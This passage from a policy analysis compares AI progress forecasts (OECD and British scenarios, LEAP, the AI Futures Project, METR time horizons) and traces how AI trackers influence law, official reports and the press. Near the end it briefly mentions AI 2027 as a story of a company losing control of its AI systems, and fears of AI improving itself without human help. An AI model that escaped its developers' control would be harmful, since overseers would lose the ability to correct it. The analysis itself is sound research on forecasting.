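The authors also interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists known for their warnings about AI. Eight worked at universities, one worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, and none worked for a company that builds leading models. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios, and delegations from nine countries, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, contributed comments.

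Each scenario has a historical parallel:

- **Progress stalls.** AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025, though easier to use. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots.
- **Progress slows.** AI does clearly defined computer tasks that would take a person hours or days, but still learns little once in use. Researchers found new antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and far fewer afterwards.
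- **Progress continues.** AI does professional tasks on a computer that would take a person about a month, within limits that people set. The parallel is Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power roughly every two years for five decades.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks, while robots still lag. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020.

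Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities advance faster than others. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason and create well but cannot retain what they learn on the job. The two variants of the fastest scenario are superintelligence and human-level AI in every ability, including physical ones.

Hobbs and colleagues rate every scenario on the OECD's nine capability scales. When progress stalls, all nine ratings stay at 2 or 3. When it accelerates, seven reach 5, the human level, and the two for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach 4. The tables show each change "from 2025", but the starting ratings describe AI in late 2024, so they leave out a year of progress before the scenarios begin.

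The paper concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios, and it assigns them no probabilities on the grounds that the uncertainty is too great. But it reports that the experts' expectations for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios. That amounts to a rough forecast, although the experts had little confidence in it and considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

### From METR's trend to 2030

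To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI completes half the time. They did this for seven kinds of task. In software engineering they started from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. (Their text also gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, presumably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.)

If progress continues at the same rate, eight doublings take 56 months, from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to April 2030:

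137 × 2⁸ = 137 × 256 = 35,072 minutes ≈ 585 hours

The paper converts 585 hours to 24 days, which is right only if a person works 24 hours a day. METR counts the hours a person spends on the task, so 585 hours is 73 eight-hour days, or about 15 working weeks. The scenario describes tasks that take roughly a month, less than a third of the time the paper's own calculation implies.

The same problem affects their upper limit. They stop extrapolating at one month because they expect the measure to stop being useful beyond that point, but they count a month as 730 hours, which is about 18 working weeks.

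The other scenarios change the doubling time. In the slowdown scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so the first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months. In the acceleration scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This table applies these rules to software engineering, counting from August 2025.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Implied horizon, November 2026 | Horizon in mid-2030, as printed | The same in 40-hour weeks |
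|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4.6 hours | 4 hours | 0.1 |
| Slows | 30% longer each time | 8 hours | 2 days | 1.2 |
| Continues | Always 7 months | 10 hours | 24 days | 15 |
| Accelerates | 10% shorter each time | 11 hours | Over a month | Over 18 |

Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% is "relatively arbitrary". The accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% quicker, and in 2034 if each were 3% quicker. Extrapolating a steep trend from few data points can also give strange results. In the scenario where progress continues, for example, the longest task that AI can do by operating an ordinary computer grows from under two minutes in 2025 to over a month in 2030.

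### What AI has already overtaken

The stalling scenario was out of date when the OECD published it. It has AI completing four-hour software tasks in 2030, but METR's estimate for the best model had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month of publication. Even the bottom of METR's wide margin of error, 5.3 hours, was above four hours.

METR's November 2026 update put the horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week. That is close to the 48 hours that the slowing scenario gives for mid-2030, and nearly four times what even the accelerating scenario implied for November 2026. On this measure, AI has therefore advanced faster than in any of the four scenarios. METR used different tasks for the newer figure, which could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

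AI has advanced even further in mathematics. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics but struggles with novel problems. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That same month, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. AI has already reached the researcher-level mathematical reasoning that the slowing scenario projects by 2030.

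AI has not fully reached the continuing scenario, in which it carries out month-long professional projects with high reliability. The best models still fall short on METR's tasks that require judgement and on Epoch AI's own office work. The social and physical parts of the scenarios are harder to check because the OECD's latest ratings date from November 2024.

AI progress could still stop. Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau, but AI would then be far more capable than in their stalling scenario. A government that uses the paper to plan for a standstill should start from what AI could do in late 2026.

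### The British scenarios

The British Government Office for Science published a similar exercise, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), four months after the OECD. AI progress slows in two of its five scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. Progress doesn't stop in any of them, which fits the evidence better than the OECD's set does. *AI Scenarios 2030* used METR's 12-hour estimate, while the OECD's evidence stopped at GPT-5.

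The British scenarios also cover more of AI's effects on society. In "Augmented Growth", AI progress continues, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. "Transformation Economy" has similar technology, but AI replaces people in most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad. The OECD describes what AI can do in each scenario but says little about who gains or loses.

Staff chose the scenarios in the first British set, from 2023, more systematically. They picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update kept the method and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

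Like the OECD, the Government Office for Science gives no probabilities, but its key findings include forecasts in words. It states that AI capabilities "will continue to increase" and expects a few companies to keep dominating the market for the most advanced models. A reader could check both forecasts in 2030, though the second would need a definition of dominance.

### Forecasts that the AI Index borrows

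Stanford's AI Index mostly covers past developments, but earlier editions also borrowed forecasts. The 2024 edition included Epoch AI's projection that developers could run out of high-quality text for training as early as that year. The 2025 edition gave a revised projection that they would use up the available text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% range). Epoch AI had meanwhile concluded that developers could get more out of carefully filtered web pages and could train on the same text several times. Readers of both editions could see how much the estimate had changed, but Stanford doesn't keep a record of how its borrowed forecasts turn out.

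The 2026 edition borrows more forecasts, with 68 from the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in its public opinion chapter. Placing them beside opinion polls lets Stanford present them as a measurement of what people expect, without endorsing them.

LEAP compares forecasts from experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than a quarter of the experts (63) were computer scientists, and the rest were 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier research and were especially engaged, although the institute weights their answers to match the American population.

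Panellists estimate the probability of an event by a given date, or the future value of a quantity, and explain their reasoning. For example, panellists in the second wave estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Experts generally expect faster progress than the public does, according to the AI Index. Their median forecast is that generative AI will assist 18% of American work hours by 2030. The news site Aigazine gives the starting level as 4.1%. LEAP's panellists mostly expected about 4% at the end of 2025, and Todd reports that the actual figure was 5.7%. To get from there to 18% in five years, use would have to grow by about 26% a year:

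(18 ÷ 5.7)^(1/5) ≈ 1.26

That looks achievable, but an 18% median doesn't mean that most experts expect something close to 18%. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

One LEAP result also shows how easily a borrowed forecast can change its meaning. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress, but the institute at first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress.

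These are different things, because someone who felt certain that 23 out of 100 panellists would choose "rapid" would answer 23% while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and announcement after critics pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Aigazine's article still describes experts as putting "23% odds" on rapid progress.

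LEAP's early forecasts mostly underestimated the pace of change. Todd, a panellist, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most panellists, but AI passed that level a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. LEAP collected its first forecasts in the summer of 2025, so some of the panel's expectations were already out of date when the AI Index came out in April 2026.

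### What the specialist groups expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about human-level AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

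The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Someone who held all of these median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and would put the overall chance at 50% around 2057. A footnote in the institute's post gives a stricter definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on most non-physical work. The institute will need to settle on one definition if anyone is to score the forecast.

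The same survey asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Their median forecasts for the longest task AI could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes at that rate. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches eight hours in about five months, so AI may already have reached the level that the median expert expected in 2030.

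The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

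| Forecaster | Survey or publication date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 80% by 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 80% by 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

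LEAP's definition requires AI to be on sale, affordable and recognised by most of a large panel. Its forecasts also allow for deliberate slowdowns and predate the evidence behind the November update. But these differences can't explain the whole gap. The LEAP experts' medians imply about a 20% chance by 2039, compared with at least 35% by the end of 2027 for something broadly similar. The two groups disagree about how quickly AI will take over its own development and how much that will speed up progress.

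A report by METR was the most important of many pieces of evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's mind. METR had judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at the low end the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

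The project's forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the team considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers, later moved to late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought it forward to mid-2028. These changes are a reason to treat any one date with caution, although the large amount of new evidence in 2026 gave forecasters good reason to revise their dates.

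### Should the OECD give probabilities?

The Government Office for Science bases its case for scenarios on deep uncertainty, in which people don't even know the range of possible outcomes. It argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve such uncertainty, so governments should test their policies against several futures.

Forecasters' recent mistakes support this argument. LEAP's superforecasters have excellent records in geopolitics but were among the worst at predicting AI progress. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that its developers now believe is happening. A government that had planned around the most likely outcome would have been badly prepared.

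Scenarios didn't solve the problem either, because by November 2026 AI's performance on software tasks was ahead of all four that the OECD had published. Hobbs and colleagues warn that their scenarios don't cover every plausible outcome, but a government that tested its policies only against those four would not have prepared for this pace. More data did reduce the uncertainty, since METR's measurements were enough to rule out the OECD's stalling scenario for software.

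Scenarios have a diplomatic advantage because governments that disagree about how to regulate AI can all accept that four futures are plausible. If the OECD put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 20%, governments that wanted strict rules and those that didn't would have good reason to dispute the number. Hobbs and colleagues give only uncertainty as their reason for avoiding probabilities, but including one would also be awkward in a paper that member governments comment on.

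Scenarios are harder to use when a government has to choose what to pay for. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, but only if AI progress accelerates. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. A minister can't tell from the OECD's paper whether that chance is 2% or 40%, but still has to decide, and so must rely on some probability, even if it is only a hunch or an assumption that each of the four scenarios has a 25% chance.

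Some policies, such as better monitoring of AI, may be worthwhile in every scenario. Probabilities matter most when deciding whether to make expensive preparations for one particular future, since these are not worthwhile in every scenario.

Probabilities also make mistakes easier to measure. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 at 7%. If OpenAI's solution counts, the forecast's Brier score is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. Todd could then look for causes, one of which was that many of his early forecasts fell halfway between the slow trend from before 2024 and the faster one since. He had corrected this by the end of 2025. The LEAP report, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), similarly argues that earlier surveys of opinion about AI rarely quantified people's views, which made the surveys less useful for guiding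 and evaluating policy.

An institution can combine the two methods. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story, but its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it includes figures that people can check. Co-author Eli Lifland acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vaguer story is more likely to be true. But the detail allowed Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, to calculate that AI was advancing at about 65% of the story's pace. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised this estimate to 70–90%. Some things happened faster than in the story. For example, the story had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

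Another option is to ask forecasters for probabilities within a scenario. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters forecast how much progress would speed up and how society would change, given hypothetical results from tests of how well AI can do AI research. A government can use such answers without first deciding how likely the test results are.

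As a smaller step, the OECD could publish a software time horizon for each scenario in every year until 2030. It already has the 2030 values, and its members would not have to agree on any probability. Anyone could then see which scenario AI was following, and the OECD would know when to replace the scenarios.

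## How the trackers and the specialist groups influence governments and the press

The OECD is the only one of these organisations whose wording has been written into law in Europe and the United States. But government analysts studying where AI is heading take far more of their figures from Epoch AI and METR than from the AI Index or the State of AI Report. Both reports also get press coverage, and one of the State of AI Report's former authors went on to lead a government institute.

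### The OECD's wording in law

The EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems", so it does not cover products that fall outside its definition of that term. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) call the definition decisive for understanding what the Act covers. The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, together with the Act's bans on certain practices.

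When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it defined AI by listing programming techniques. The law that the EU passed in 2024 follows the OECD's definition instead. Both the final law and the OECD's definition describe a "machine-based system" that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

The main difference is that the Act's definition requires some autonomy, while the OECD notes in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release. The Act's definition also includes adaptiveness, but only as something a system "may exhibit", so a model that never learns after its release can still count as an AI system.

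*Recital 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for a definition of AI "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. Deloitte's *Defining AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide for companies, names the OECD among the organisations the EU consulted. The Act's definition is also nearly identical in wording to the OECD's, which is stronger evidence of the OECD's influence than either document.

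However, the influence ran in both directions. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, while EU negotiators were finishing the Act, and Euractiv reported at the time that the revision was meant to inform the Act. Most EU countries also belong to the OECD, so many of the same governments approved both texts. The OECD contributed a wording that the United States, Japan and others had already accepted, which helps companies that sell in several markets.

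Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition of AI almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Donald Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which set out to reverse much of Joe Biden's approach, kept that definition. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems is closer to the OECD's newer definition. The G20 group of large economies also adopted principles in 2019 that drew on the OECD's AI principles.

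The OECD has influenced law because governments negotiate there, not because of OECD.AI's charts, so this influence is weak evidence that ministers use the observatory.

No law seems to give a specialist group a comparable role. The closest connection is through the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimates help outsiders judge which models have passed that threshold, but they have no legal force, and developers have to notify the Commission themselves. METR joined a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute set up in 2024, along with more than 200 companies, universities and other groups. The AI Index and the State of AI Report have no formal role either.

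### Whom official reports cite

Three official documents from 2026 discuss what AI may be able to do by 2030, and their reference lists show where the evidence came from. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on general-purpose AI for governments, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists many of those countries, including China, but not the United States. The other two are the OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues and the British Government Office for Science's scenarios.

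The safety report is by far the longest. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the report, gives its number of references as 1,451. The table covers references 140 to 226, which mostly support the safety report's sections on what AI can do now and by 2030. The counts include papers by each group's staff.

| Document | References counted | Epoch AI | METR | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Index | State of AI Report |
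|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (numbers 140–226) | 87 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OECD scenarios | 155 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| British scenarios | about 160 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch AI has 40 references, the AI Index has two, and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, has none. Epoch AI's share would almost certainly be smaller across the whole safety report, because most of the report's other chapters deal with risks and safeguards, which Epoch AI studies less.

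The three documents cite Epoch AI mainly for its work on the inputs to AI. Bengio and colleagues use it to estimate how long developers can keep enlarging training runs before they lack enough text, chips or electricity. The Government Office for Science also uses it for the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, and for early evidence that AI can do some coding tasks that take people weeks. All three documents cite METR for the length of tasks that AI can complete.

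Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert in its survey predicted that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

Hobbs and colleagues cite the AI Index for only one figure, a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 between 2022 and 2024. Even that figure is probably based partly on Epoch AI's price data.

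Reference counts can understate the trackers' influence. Stanford and Benaich mostly compile other people's results, and a careful author who finds a figure in a compilation will cite the original. Other authors cite a source that republishes the tracker's data. In its scenarios, the British Government Office for Science cites Our World in Data for funding of private AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Our World in Data takes that series from the AI Index, which uses the same threshold, so Stanford supplied evidence for the scenarios without appearing in their references.

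### One measurement in several reports

The three documents are less independent than they look. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated METR's time horizons to put numbers on their scenarios. Bengio and colleagues reprinted those scenarios in their safety report and also cited METR directly. The Government Office for Science then cited METR, the OECD and the safety report. A minister who read all three might think that three teams had separately confirmed METR's trend.

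The safety report and the OECD's scenarios, which the report presents as expert-informed, also drew on many of the same experts. Of the nine people whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, seven had roles in the safety report. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and six others were senior advisers. An eighth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped run the report's secretariat.

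Copying also introduces errors. Bengio and colleagues report that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, half the time on tasks of 2.5 hours, and less than 25% of the time on tasks of four hours. Under METR's formula, the first two rates imply a success rate of about 40% at four hours, and the rate would not drop below 25% until tasks took about ten hours. Bengio and colleagues may have used raw results from a few long tasks, but their four-hour figure makes AI look much less capable on long tasks than METR's curve does.

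Two accurate uses of METR's data can also give opposite impressions. Bengio and colleagues put the doubling time for software tasks at roughly seven months, METR's long-run average at the time. The Government Office for Science writes that the horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise, or about seven and a half doublings in 23 months:

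23 ÷ log₂(180) ≈ 3.1 months per doubling

The horizon roughly triples in a year if it doubles every seven months, but grows 16-fold if it doubles every three. Even the bottom of METR's range for the later estimate, 5.3 hours, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Officials who based their plans on the safety report in spring 2026 would have expected far slower progress than officials who read the British scenarios that summer.

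The trackers rely on the same specialist groups, but only for some subjects. Stanford uses Epoch AI's data for most of the AI Index's opening account of models, training compute and the world's stock of AI chips. It also uses the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts, but relies mainly on other sources for business, medicine, education and policy. Benaich's State of AI Report includes some results from Epoch AI and METR among many others. The OECD relies on the specialist groups mainly for its work on the future.

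The specialist groups use little data from the trackers, but they do use each other's. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about scores on FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, and the AI Futures Project builds its forecasts on METR's measurements. Stanford relies on Epoch AI's database for its most quoted comparison of countries and would have to build a new one if Epoch AI closed. Epoch AI could carry on almost unchanged without the AI Index.

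### Moves into government

Ian Hogarth's career is the clearest link between a tracker and a government. In June 2023, eight months after Hogarth's last State of AI Report, Rishi Sunak's government appointed him to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend on AI safety. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

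The State of AI Report helped make Hogarth known as an expert, but it was probably not the main reason for his appointment. Two months earlier he had published a long essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI", and as an investor he already knew many of the people who ran AI companies.

The institute Hogarth led has since supported the safety report and collaborated with the Government Office for Science on the British scenarios, two of the three documents in the table. The State of AI Report appears in neither set of counted references, so Hogarth's influence did not make his former publication an official source.

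Among the specialist groups, the closest parallel is Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency objected, fearing his links to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. He was also well qualified, because he had helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback that most leading developers use.

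Members of the AI Index's steering committee have advised the US government. James Manyika and Jack Clark joined its National AI Advisory Committee in 2022, with Manyika as vice-chair. Terah Lyons advised the Obama White House on technology before joining the index.

Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of the Stanford institute that publishes the AI Index, was one of three experts who led a working group on frontier AI for California's governor. State legislators drew on the group's 2025 report when they wrote SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The report influenced legislation more directly than any edition of the index is known to have done, but that influence came from Li's standing and the group's own work.

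People from both the trackers and the specialist groups also helped write the safety report. Nestor Maslej, who led the 2025 AI Index, was one of its four core writers, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI was in the larger writing group. The informal reviewers included Manyika and Raymond Perrault from the AI Index, Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Although Stanford had the more senior writer, Epoch AI has 13 of the counted references and the AI Index has one, so personal connections don't explain Epoch AI's lead. A likelier reason is that Epoch AI had studied the questions the writers needed to answer.

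### Three kinds of press coverage

Journalists usually treat the AI Index as a list of findings. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* fits more than a dozen into a short article, including findings on test scores, investment, jobs for young programmers and trust in government. *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, a summary by the United Nations University, goes through all nine chapters and calls the index "independent" and "unbiased". It mentions that the steering committee includes industry experts, but not that some of them work for companies whose models the index compares.

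Neither article quotes an outside expert, and both pass on mistakes or ambiguities from the index, or add their own.

| What readers learn | Where | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the SWE-bench coding test rose from 60% to nearly 100% | The Decoder | These are shares of a human baseline; the leading model fixed 76.8% of the bugs |
| Generative AI reached 53% global adoption | UNU | The survey covered Americans aged 18 to 64 |
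| Adoption in the United Arab Emirates is 54% | UNU | Stanford's chart gives 64% |
| The best models from six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are within 25 rating points | UNU | The best Chinese model was 39 points behind the leader |

The two articles also describe one of the index's most quoted results differently. The Decoder reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public see AI's impact on the job market positively, while UNU gives the same percentages as the shares who expect AI to improve how people do their jobs. These are different questions, since someone can expect AI to make work more pleasant and also to leave fewer people with jobs.

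UNU reports 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China, but Stanford's report now lists 59 and 35. Stanford probably updated the count after the first release. Articles based on the earlier version remain online, so readers will keep finding the old numbers.

METR became famous for its graph of time horizons, which people have called "the most important chart in the world", according to ErnestScribbler. A single rising line is much easier to remember than a 400-page report, but it is also easier to misuse. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review, in covering the November 2026 update, said people had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures were complicated.

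The coverage of that update was more critical than the two articles about the AI Index. It gave as much space to the models' failures on tasks requiring judgement as to their progress in coding. It also quoted Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to become a professor at Berkeley, who welcomed the more open-ended tests but said that much more work was needed. Kinniment and colleagues had themselves warned in the update's title that AI's abilities were "getting harder to measure".

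METR's fame has also brought it closer scrutiny. Within eight weeks in autumn 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, and separately ErnestScribbler, published re-analyses of its time horizons, and a critic of AI forecasts attacked the way people extrapolate from those horizons. Critics can readily test a chart with one clear claim, but an error in one of the AI Index's hundreds of claims can go unnoticed for longer.

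That critic was Naam (2026), whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

METR warns that its tasks are tidier than real work, so these gaps are mainly a problem for people who read the chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. They are a more serious problem for *AI 2027*, which describes AI doing real research inside a company.

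*AI 2027* spread as a story about a company losing control of its own systems, which readers could follow even if they had no interest in statistics. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed it at length with The New York Times, first for an article and then on the columnist Ross Douthat's podcast. The scenario has rarely appeared in official reference lists, but it reached at least one very senior politician.

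### Officials who read them

US Vice-President JD Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's paper and worried about the risks it described. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Two months later the administration published an AI Action Plan that aimed to speed up American AI. There is no sign that the paper changed the administration's course.

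India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, objected at Davos in January 2026 when another speaker placed India in a second tier of AI countries, saying that Stanford ranked it third. The ranking gave him a respected source for a position he already held, and officials whose countries rank lower have less reason to mention it.

Organisations also make claims about their own influence, which need outside confirmation. Editions of the AI Index have stated that senior policymakers in the United States, Britain and the EU refer to it. This claim is plausible but includes no example of a decision the Index influenced. The OECD's website presents the paper by Hobbs and colleagues as a contribution to the International AI Safety Report. That claim is well supported, because Bengio credits OECD research in the report's foreword and the paper's scenarios fill several pages.

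The Government Office for Science says that departments have widely used its earlier scenarios to test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. The departments could confirm this, but the office doesn't name any policy that they changed as a result.

Even a confirmed citation shows only that an author found a source useful. An official may decide first and look for supporting figures later, or might have reached the same conclusion from another source. Showing that a tracker changed a decision would require something like an earlier draft with a different plan, or a participant's account of what changed the decision.

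The three documents that cite the specialist groups most are also not closely tied to any decision. Each carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the governments or organisations behind it. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the British scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test policies against them.

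The office that develops the British scenarios has changed its mind in one documented case. Its 2023 set included a future called "AI Disappoints", which became "Slow Burn" in the 2026 set because the office now considers it unlikely that AI will "conclusively disappoint". The office's introduction uses METR's time horizons as a leading example of AI's progress since 2023. METR's measurements probably contributed to the revision, but so did evidence that officials could see for themselves, such as the spread of ChatGPT and the sums companies were investing.

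### Effective altruism and industry

Critics argue that effective altruism's money has given it too much influence over AI policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. It later reported on the foundation's grants to RAND, a research organisation that had helped with Biden's executive order on AI. Horizon described its programme as nonpartisan, and RAND denied that donors determined its conclusions.

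The argument about Horizon and RAND extends to the four specialist groups because they share much of the same funding. On this view, the danger is more that donors decide what Epoch AI and METR measure than that either group would falsify a number. Governments have detailed measurements of how quickly AI is approaching human abilities, partly because people worried about catastrophe paid for them. Nobody has paid as much for equally good measurements of wrongful loan refusals or the effects of surveillance.

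The safety report offers some support for this concern. Its first edition, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second leaves these out to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio gives practical reasons for the change, including a wish to complement a new UN scientific panel that could cover the broader issues. The governments at the 2023 summit that commissioned the series had also emphasised the most advanced systems. The narrower scope suits EA donors' interests, but that doesn't show that the donors caused it.

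Defenders of the specialist groups can point out that sceptics also worked on the report. Its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, both sceptical of predictions that AI will soon transform the economy. Kapoor, who shares much of Narayanan's scepticism, was in the writing group. Defenders can also note that participating countries chose their own representatives on the advisory panel.

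The groups also publish results that don't fit an alarming story. One of the four METR works that Hobbs and colleagues cite is the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Outsiders can check much of the work, as the recent re-analyses of METR's chart show. These replies answer the charge of biased results well, but they answer the charge that donors choose the subjects less well.

A similar criticism concerns industry, which supplies the AI Index with donors and steering committee members. The safety report's reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the report's 87 counted references, 27 have an asterisk, which marks works that AI companies published or that their employees largely wrote. The EA-rooted groups Epoch AI, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute have 16 between them. The British list has 16 entries under the names of Anthropic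 and OpenAI alone, compared with 15 for Epoch AI.

A company's account of its own product needs more checking than a university's, and outsiders often lack the access to do it. The usual defence of including company research in official reports is that companies know things about their models that nobody else does, so leaving it out would make the reports worse. Bengio and colleagues add that the writers had full control of the text and reviewers could only make suggestions.

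METR's work with companies combines the two kinds of influence. Its November 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America, but it still provoked fears that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Readers had to trust METR, which has roots in effective altruism, to judge evidence that Anthropic had allowed it to see.

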